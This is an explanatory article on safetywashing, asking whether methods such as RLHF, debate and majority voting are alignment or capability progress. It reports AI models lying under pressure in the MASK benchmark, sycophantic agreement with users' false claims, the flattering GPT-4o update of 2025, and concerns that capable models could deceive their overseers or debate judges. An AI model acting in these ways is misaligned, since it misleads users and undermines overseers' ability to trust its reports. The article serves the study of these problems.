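# When capability techniques are counted as alignment progress

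## Capability, alignment and the meaning of safetywashing

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend. AI safety is a wider field that aims to prevent or reduce the harms such systems cause. Both overlap with ordinary machine learning research, which usually aims to make models perform better, and several well-known methods fall within this overlap. Researchers have trained chatbots on human ratings, had copies of a model criticise one another's answers, and rewarded models for each correct step of their reasoning. They have presented all of these methods as ways to align or supervise AI, but the methods can also make models better at their tasks. Critics hold that much of this work is capability research labelled as alignment or safety research. Its defenders reply that a method that gets AI systems to do what people want will usually make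 them more useful too, so a gain in performance does not count against the method.

### Why the terms overlap

General capability is how well a model performs across many tasks that need knowledge, reasoning or planning. Researchers usually estimate it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend.

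If alignment means delivering what the user wants, capability gains can count as alignment progress. The user of a chess engine wants it to win, and a stronger engine wins more games, so under this definition every gain in playing strength is a gain in alignment. A faster computer chip would also be an alignment advance, since it lets the engine examine more positions before each move.

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, avoids this result by defining an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant who buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, is aligned but mistaken. Better knowledge would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned. On this definition, a weak chess engine that plays every move to win is as well aligned as a world champion. The definition is hard to apply, however.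 Christiano concedes that it is unclear what "intention" or "motive" means for an AI system, and an observer who sees only the results of a game cannot easily tell whether the engine played badly or was not trying to win.

A recent experiment measures an AI agent's ability separately from its fidelity to a user's request, at least in everyday computer work. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) started from 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. The researchers removed a necessary piece of information from the user's instructions, put it somewhere the agent would normally look, such as a file, and placed an irrelevant instruction beside it. Their score multiplies two rates. The first is how often the agent finishes the task after seeing the missing information, counting only tasks it could solve with full instructions. The second is how often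 it ignores the irrelevant instruction. GPT-5.5 solved 73% of the original tasks but scored 23% on this measure, mostly because it also carried out the irrelevant instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 70% and scored 72%.

Capability and alignment are only partly separate. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) compares how well models identify the task a user has in mind. Differences in capability explain 43% of the variation between models on one set of tasks and 50% on another. On a shopping task that all 14 models could do about equally well, their alignment scores still varied almost threefold. Neither experiment measures motive in Christiano's sense, but both show that a capability score is a poor substitute for an alignment score, even on routine work.

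Some researchers do not want the separation at all. Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Scopes of Alignment*, count competence, meaning the knowledge and skills a model needs for its purpose, as part of alignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe three ideals that go by the name:

- Task reliability: the system does what its developers or users want it to do. On this view, aligning a model simply means improving how well it carries out tasks.
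- Social judiciousness: the system does not create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
- Takeover avoidance: the system does not work towards undesirable outcomes in the real world, above all the loss of human control.

A researcher who holds the first view can therefore call a better-performing model better aligned in good faith. According to *the problem with the word alignment*, an essay on the resulting disagreement, many mainstream AI researchers use "alignment" this way, and people at the core of the AI-risk community dismiss their work as "just safety-washed capabilities research".

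Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. A project can have that aim and still fail to make AI safer. Whether a more capable model is also a safer one depends on the harm in question. Some harms come from errors, and better performance reduces those. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that a chatbot that gives more factual answers is less likely to mislead its users, which is also why people so easily confuse improvements in performance with improvements in safety. Other harms come from competence used for bad ends. Jha and colleagues give the example of hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Fewer hallucinations mean less misinformation, but a researcher worried about takeover may object to the same improvement, because a more factually accurate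 model could also be better at deceiving the people who oversee it.

Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people or weaker models supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check. Such methods inherently advance capabilities as well as alignment. If a method helps a supervisor pick the better of two answers that she could not have written herself, developers can train the model on her choices, and the model will give better answers. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that advance both fields, includes scalable oversight and recommends such projects to researchers in either field.

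### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

"Truthfulness" covers accuracy, calibration and honesty, and only accuracy is a matter of knowing more. A model is accurate when what it believes is true. It is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. It is honest when it says what it believes. The word "belief" is contentious when applied to models, and researchers generally use it to mean the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another.

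Calibration, accuracy and honesty are distinct properties, and a model can have one without the others. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is calibrated but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. A model that has learned a common misconception and repeats it is honest but inaccurate.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) examines the reverse case, an accurate model that is dishonest. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The experimenters put a model in a situation that gave it a reason to misstate the fact, then asked about the fact three times in neutral terms to establish the model's belief. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief, but did not count evasive answers as lies. The most capable models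 tended to hold correct beliefs on more than 70% of the facts, but none of the leading models was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%.

The experimenters then ranked 27 models by the computing power used to train them. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 87%, where 100% is perfect agreement) but less honest (−60%). Part of the negative correlation may be an artefact, because the test cannot record a lie about a fact on which a model has no consistent belief, and smaller models probably have more such gaps. Even so, the result does not support the idea that models become honest simply by getting larger.

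Calibration can also get worse as models become more useful. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of how closely safety benchmarks track general capability, found that calibration error was on average 11.5% higher in chat models than in the base models they were built from. A higher score on a question-answering test is thus evidence of accuracy but doesn't establish calibration or honesty. Developers have not always made this distinction. *The MASK Benchmark* cites a 2023 document in which the AI company Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models were "providing accurate and factual information".

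### The alignment tax

Capability and alignment research would be easy to tell apart if making a model safer always made it worse at its job. The alignment tax is the performance lost or the extra resources spent to make a model safer. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides it into lost performance, the effort and money that go into alignment, and the delay before a model is ready for release. One of these can rise without the others. For example, paying thousands of people to rate a chatbot's answers adds to development costs even if the resulting chatbot is better at everything.

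People call the alignment tax negative when the safer method also performs better. This is the best possible outcome for anyone who wants developers to adopt safety methods, since Leike notes that companies in a highly competitive market cannot accept a large tax. But it also adds to critics' suspicion, because companies have every reason to develop a method that improves their products anyway, and money meant for safety may add little.

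### Where the word safetywashing came from

The word became common among AI safety researchers after Scholl (2022) proposed it on 1 July in a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Safetywashing*. Scholl modeled it on greenwashing, in which companies portray themselves or their products as kinder to the environment than they are. The post opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. By Scholl's account, which rests on a book critical of the company, Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on advertisements about it. Scholl expected that as AI alignment drew more money and attention, more people would likewise have an incentive to make their projects look friendlier to alignment than they were. Scholl's example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this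 as the "safest path to general intelligence".

Scholl did not claim that all greenwashing is deceitful or useless. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment a little, and some of the people who put them up do care about it, although hotels might care less if water and power were cheaper. Similarly, an AI researcher may well be sincere and have a method that helps somewhat, but this doesn't show that the work should count as alignment progress.

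Scholl may not have been the first to use the word "safetywashing". A commenter, jacquesthibs, remembered hearing it often while working in AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack. Scholl had searched LessWrong and Google beforehand and found little. The account of earlier use relies on one person's memory, but it is plausible because critics of corporate AI ethics programmes were using a similar term, "machinewashing", around that time.

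A commenter on a later post, *beware safety washing* (2023), identified a weak point in the analogy. Outsiders can check a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. The 2024 benchmark study answers part of this objection by relying on measurement instead of motive. It uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting work as safety progress when the work does not improve safety more than other properties, whether or not anyone means to mislead. Usage still varies. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) applies the word to ordinary growth in model size and computing power that passes for safety progress. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) extends it to companies that publish information or satisfy formal metrics without making anything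 safer, which need not involve capability.

### Four claims a paper may make

A charge of safetywashing is hard to assess until it is clear what the paper in question claims. There are four possibilities, and a single paper may make several of them:

1. The performance claim: the method raises task performance.
2. The safety claim: the method improves a safety property, such as honesty or resistance to misuse.
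3. The differential claim: the method improves safety more than capability.
4. The supervision claim: people will need the method to supervise systems stronger than today's.

If having a second model check a first model's answers to mathematics problems raises the share of correct answers from 70% to 80% in a fair comparison, the method improves performance. This result does not show whether the first model would admit to an error when it had a reason to hide one, so a safety claim needs a test of that kind. Navaie (2026) explains in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what a system cannot be made to do, including by people trying to break it. For alignment research, the 0.1% of cases that failed are therefore more informative than a score of 99.9%. In a pilot survey of ten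 alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent check of its central claim, though the small sample and single coder make these proportions rough.

There are exceptions where the harm is itself an error. If a medical model makes fewer wrong diagnoses, one experiment can show that both its performance and its safety have improved. The experiment still does not show differential progress, which is an improvement in the balance between safety and dangerous ability. Showing that requires measuring safety and capability on the same models and having a way to compare them. A training method might halve a model's rate of lying but also make it much better at planning cyberattacks. The claim that the method improved safety would be true, but the balance could have worsened.

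The supervision claim is a forecast, so experiments on present models can provide only indirect evidence for or against it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the usual approach, called "sandwiching". Researchers choose a subject in which the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert, let the supervisor use the oversight method, and have the expert judge how well it worked. They hope that a method that succeeds there will also succeed where no expert exists, but this extrapolation could fail if a model is capable enough to mislead its experts.

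The supervision claim can also be true when the differential claim is false. A method might only raise accuracy today but become indispensable once human raters can no longer judge a model's work. To make that case, its supporters have to show that simpler supervision will fail and that no other tools will compensate. One counter-argument in the 2024 benchmark study is that other tools, such as lie detectors for AI systems and monitors that flag unusual behaviour, could handle many of the failures that scalable oversight is meant to catch.

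## Training on human feedback: the first large dispute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a second model, trained on human ratings, scores highly. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, and a team at OpenAI then extended it to language models. Several members of that team saw it as a first step towards supervising more capable systems. RLHF also helped turn language models into commercial products, and alignment researchers have argued ever since about whether developing it did more good than harm.

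### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict the next word of a text. The team hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six paired comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity small across all pairs:

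loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Here r is the reward of each answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the gap between the two rewards into a probability.

Suppose the reward model gives one answer 2.3 and another 1.2. The gap is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the model predicts a 75% chance that a contractor will prefer the first answer. If the contractor does, the loss is −log 0.75, or about 0.29. If the contractor prefers the second answer, the loss is −log 0.25, or about 1.39, and training narrows the gap or reverses it. Rewards of 102.3 and 101.2 would give the same prediction, because the prediction depends only on the gap. Rewards therefore predict which answer people would choose, not whether that answer is true.

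In the third step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Without it, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. For each answer the training maximises

r − β log(p_new / p_start)

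where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the tuned model and the starting model assign to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a known result about where this process ends if it runs perfectly: each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1.1, a β of 1 makes the better-rated answer three times as common as the other. Halving β makes it nine times as common. A mild preference among raters can thus become a strong habit in the model.

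### Where capability enters

Training on human feedback rewards the answers raters prefer, whether they prefer them for being more honest or for being better written, better reasoned or better informed. Most of the InstructGPT prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and nearly half asked the model to write something. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, but asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

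Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. The small model is very unlikely to have contained more knowledge than one a hundred times its size, so most of its advantage must have come from following instructions. Some safety properties also improved. In tasks such as summarization, where answers should use only the supplied text, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%. Toxic output fell by about a quarter when the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, but measures of social bias did not improve significantly. The training also lowered scores on several academic tests. The researchers called this an alignment tax and removed much of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original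 training.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found the tax only in small models, which did worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on tests without worked examples in the prompt and as well as before on tests with them. RLHF on ordinary conversation also improved the programming of models already trained on code, presumably because they followed instructions better. The researchers called these gains "alignment bonuses" and concluded that developers had little reason to release models without such training. A critic could cite the same result as evidence that RLHF is a capability technique.

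### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano, who in 2018 defined alignment in terms of what a system is trying to do, helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and published a defence of that work in 2023. He started from the view that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it towards the actions they rate highly. Simple versions of this approach will probably run into trouble, because people cannot easily judge the consequences of what a very capable system does, and a system might behave well only until it could do irreversible damage. But before 2017, most researchers Christiano talked to had little interest in these deeper problems because they thought learning from expensive human judgements was impractical for more ordinary reasons.

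Christiano argued that a field usually advances by solving its real problems one at a time. Few people will work on the hypothetical faults of a method nobody has built, and a working version lets researchers observe failures they could otherwise only predict. More ambitious proposals, such as debate and recursive reward modelling, also reuse the parts of RLHF, since they train a model on a reward learned from a costly overseer. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems' work.

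As for the harm, Christiano thought that RLHF had so far mattered little to AI companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. Christiano also thought that other people would have developed RLHF once it became valuable, and that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what language models could do, making progress more abrupt when they found out. Christiano worked on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and very roughly guessed that this work sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

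The claim about imitation is the easiest part to check, and the published evidence is against it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that learning from ranked preferences worked much better than imitation and often improved more with model size, although they compared training objectives, not finished products. In the InstructGPT study, contractors preferred the full model 73% of the time over a version trained only to imitate contractors' answers. That is a clear difference in quality, though a win rate does not measure how much more a company could earn.

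Christiano did not defend everything done with RLHF. In the same post, he rejects any "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and asks researchers to argue that their work addresses an important failure. His examples include failures too rare or too costly to train on, questions whose answers human overseers cannot easily judge, and models that appear to have information they are not giving their users. By this standard, a technique that wins higher ratings from the same raters needs further justification. A technique that needs fewer ratings might be justified if developers used the savings to replace hurried contractors with experts who had time to think.

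### Habryka's reply and the size of the harm

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, answered that ChatGPT's success had just shown how valuable RLHF was. Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it had removed a commercial bottleneck. Earlier chatbots had been hard to release because companies could not reliably stop them from saying controversial things, and RLHF gave developers finer control than writing example conversations did. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, because it had raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft.

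Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to other causes. It was easy to use and designed for conversation, the underlying model was better than GPT-3, and the public had not noticed how far language models had come. OpenAI had also released two similar models, text-davinci-002, trained by supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, trained by RLHF. Comparisons had suggested only a modest difference between them, but OpenAI might also have changed other things. Another participant suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only a little but do much more to prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers, so a modest average difference does not refute Habryka.

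Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some users, soon seemed to be a test case. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka, relying on that guess, took the hostility as evidence that supervised training could not produce a viable product. Christiano replied that Microsoft had probably done the supervised training badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Both were guessing about Microsoft's methods, so the case does little to settle the dispute.

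They came closer to agreeing when they discussed the size of the effect. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including spending inside large technology companies. By that broad measure, $10 billion is 2–5% of one year's investment, and Christiano was willing to accept the figure. He guessed that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by less than a week if it lasted only a year, and that advanced AI would have arrived 1–4 weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought that much of the new money would go directly towards general AI, and that there was some chance ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

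These numbers describe ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's "few days" covered only one person's work, so the two estimates are closer than they look. All of them are guesses about a world without ChatGPT, and nobody has a good way to check them. But if they are roughly right, the argument is about whether the safety benefits of RLHF were worth a few weeks or months.

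### Would it have happened anyway?

Christiano's claim that others would have built RLHF lowers the estimates of both harm and benefit. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by two years, they deserve credit for two extra years of research with it and blame for two extra years of commercial use. Both amounts shrink if they brought it forward by only one year. A commenter argued more bluntly that the work was roughly neutral if people would have built RLHF anyway. Christiano replied that most scientific work matters because it makes things happen sooner, which is correct but applies to the harm as well.

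The argument can still support the defence if the early years helped safety research more than they helped business. Christiano thought they did, because the team at OpenAI had done the work before it was commercially important. Early developers could also steer the industry away from improvised fixes and towards a clean method with a reward that people can adjust.

The argument that someone else would have built RLHF anyway is not enough to defend the early work, because it is unclear how much safety researchers gained from the head start. Christiano said the most compelling argument against the work's impact was that most of the research meant to build on RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. On this argument, researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked with smaller models. Christiano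 had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results with much smaller models, but underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. The early years may have done little commercial harm, but by Christiano's account they also produced less safety research than the plan had promised.

### Task preferences and human values

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside had raised a different objection in 2022, one that doesn't depend on ChatGPT's value. They argued that researchers who say they model "human values" often model task preferences, such as which of two summaries is better. Companies had collected similar judgements for years to improve translation, advertising and search. People prefer smarter models, especially when they rate usefulness, so training a model on such ratings will tend to make it more capable. Scores on benchmarks built on human preference also tend to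 rise with general capability. Task preferences are also inconsistent and tied to particular situations, so they may be a poor guide to how a much more capable system should behave in unfamiliar situations.

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted researchers to model ethical considerations such as wellbeing, fairness, promises and the wrongness of lying. These considerations contain less of the information a model needs for general tasks, so learning them should add less capability.

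Anthropic's experiments support much of the objection. Bai and colleagues collected two sets of ratings. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which the researchers then trained the model to avoid. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke than models trained on both sets. Helpfulness ratings alone therefore taught the model to do tasks well, including some it should have refused. But RLHF worked on the harmlessness ratings too, so the objection applies more to what developers ask raters to judge than to the method itself.

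Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Hendrycks and Woodside count helpfulness and "executing clear instructions" as general capabilities. Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and a helpful model must follow instructions. The small InstructGPT model that beat GPT-3 is therefore an alignment success by Ouyang and colleagues' definition and a capability gain by Hendrycks and Woodside's.

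### Sycophancy

A language model is sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It may do this even when it has the right answer available. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants on famous poems that the assistants could correctly attribute. When a user named the wrong poet, the assistants frequently went along with the mistake. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when users expressed doubt about its answers.

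To test whether human ratings encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that raters would prefer an answer. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Optimising answers against the reward model for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

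Shapira and colleagues explain how both results can occur. A small amount of optimisation makes agreement with a user's false belief more common if answers that agree earn higher average rewards than answers that correct it, and rarer if they earn lower ones. The size of the change also depends on how often the model agreed beforehand. With a reward gap of 1.1 and a β of 1, as in the earlier example, a model that agrees with a false claim half the time would come to agree 75% of the time, but one that is confident of the facts and agrees only 1% of the time would reach about 3%.

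They then measured these gaps. For each question where the user was mistaken, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions. When they sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong, and prove that this can stop the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible. They did not test the penalty in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims.

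Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for it is not always a fault in the ratings. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared preferred and rejected answers in three sets of human ratings:

| Ratings | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
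| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters preferred agreement only weakly overall, and often most strongly where the user was right. The exceptions depended on who did the rating. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena but a two-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by choosing raters and instructions more carefully. They also have to consider causes other than the ratings, since giving 14 models a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points.

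Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on each of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or reduced it in the other five. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. The largest increase at any stage after fine-tuning came when OLMo 3 was trained on tasks with checkable answers, which raised its sycophancy by 11.7 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions.

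This is good evidence that human ratings are not the only cause of sycophancy, but it does not show that RLHF plays no part. The three models learned directly from preferred and rejected answers, without the separate reward model and reinforcement learning that Shapira and colleagues analyse. Shapira and colleagues report one comparison of a model before and after this kind of training, and the model was more sycophantic afterwards. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues trace to fine-tuning may have started with human ratings.

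In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Training on rewards had thus both restrained sycophancy and made it worse, depending on which signals OpenAI used. The thumbs ratings also came from the people who had written the prompts. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes sycophancy worse, because users who hold a false belief will tend to reward answers that agree with it.

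Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good and users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it three days later. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The update had looked like progress by the measure RLHF is designed to improve, which is what people say they prefer.

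## Debate and majority voting: two methods under one name

Researchers use the word "debate" for two different procedures. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do, so that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested multi-agent debate, in which several copies of ChatGPT read one another's answers and revised their own, so that the final answer would be right more often. Multi-agent debate has no weaker judge, so its gains in accuracy are weak evidence about whether judged debate would work.

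### Judged debate

In the 2018 proposal, two models receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, and training rewards winning. After training, developers can skip the argument and use the opening answer, so the purpose of the debate is to produce a better training signal.

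The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An opponent needs only one objection that works to defeat a false answer. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One model answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. The first model objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known none of this at the start, but has to assess only the final point in dispute.

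Counting prime numbers shows the asymmetry more exactly. Suppose a model gives a wrong figure for the number of primes below one million. Its opponent asks for the count in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, so the opponent picks that half and asks the model to split it again. After about 20 halvings, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The judge catches the error with some addition and one primality test, while verifying the full count directly would have taken far too long.

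Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly short calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games. A judge who only inspects proposed answers is limited to problems whose solutions are easy to check (the class NP). They offer this as an analogy, because human judges are not algorithms and real models do not play perfectly. They write that whether lying is harder in a given setting is an empirical question.

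The experimenters tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, two players saw the whole picture, and the experimenters assigned one to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each player named a digit, they took turns revealing pixels, and the judge chose between the two digits. The honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The test was demanding because the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to succeed. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

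Neither player in the experiment could misreport a pixel, which made honesty easier. The experiment also assigned each player a side, whereas in the full proposal the models choose their own positions and may agree. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, listed two questions that the digit experiment could not settle: whether truth keeps its advantage where statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

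### Multi-agent debate

Du and colleagues gave the same question to three copies of ChatGPT. Each copy answered alone, then received the other two answers and was asked to use them to update its own. After two rounds of this, the copies usually agreed. The researchers did not assign the copies opposing sides or have a less capable judge choose between them.

On 100 grade-school math problems, one copy of the model was right 77% of the time, a majority vote of three copies 81%, and debate 85%. The four-problem difference between voting and debate could easily be chance. Debate had a clearer advantage in arithmetic, with 82% against 69% for voting. It also raised the accuracy of short biographies of computer scientists from 66% to 74%.

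In some cases all three copies began with wrong answers and finished with the right one, which no vote on the first answers could have achieved. In others they converged on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. Prompts that made the copies slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better results. Du and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning or RLHF had made the copies too quick to agree.

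### Self-consistency and shared errors

Self-consistency is a simpler way to use several answers. It samples them from a model and keeps the most common one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. Among five independent answers, the chance of exactly three right ones is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 0.346. The chance of exactly four is 0.259, and the chance of five is 0.078. The majority is therefore right 68% of the time, or 85% of the time with 25 answers.

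If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives the majority a 32% chance of being right with five answers and 15% with 25. Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is true.

Voting can improve accuracy even when each answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. If the right answer has a 40% chance and three wrong answers have 20% each, the most common of five answers is right about 51% of the time, with ties broken at random. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that with enough votes the right answer almost always wins, provided it is the most likely one. Voting is unreliable when a particular wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

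Copies of one model share their training, so a misconception biases all of their answers in the same direction. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, sampled three answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 300 questions that require combining several facts. All three answers agreed on 127 questions, but the shared answer was right on only 52% of them. Agreement between copies is weak evidence for a supervisor who cannot check the answer. If a model consistently gives a false answer, because it learned a mistake or because it has a reason to mislead, more votes only make the false answer look better supported. The same problem arises in training when developers use the majority answer as a reward.

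### Debate against voting

Du and colleagues had compared a debate that used nine responses with a vote that used three. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the mathematics experiment with the same prompts and the same version of ChatGPT, but with all 1,319 test problems and an equal number of responses:

| Responses per problem | Majority vote | Multi-agent debate |
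|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

A single response scored 76.7%, and both debate and majority voting did better. But with nine responses each, voting solved about 69 more problems than debate, and a second round of debate did not improve the score. Huang and colleagues concluded that multi-agent debate is another way to make several answers consistent, with the models reaching agreement through discussion instead of a count.

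Their other experiments suggest that revision added so little because the models could not reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Earlier studies had reported that models could improve their answers by reviewing them, but in some of these, the experimenters used the known solution to decide when to stop, so a model could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the mathematics problems. Without it, GPT-3.5 fell to 74.7% after two reviews, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

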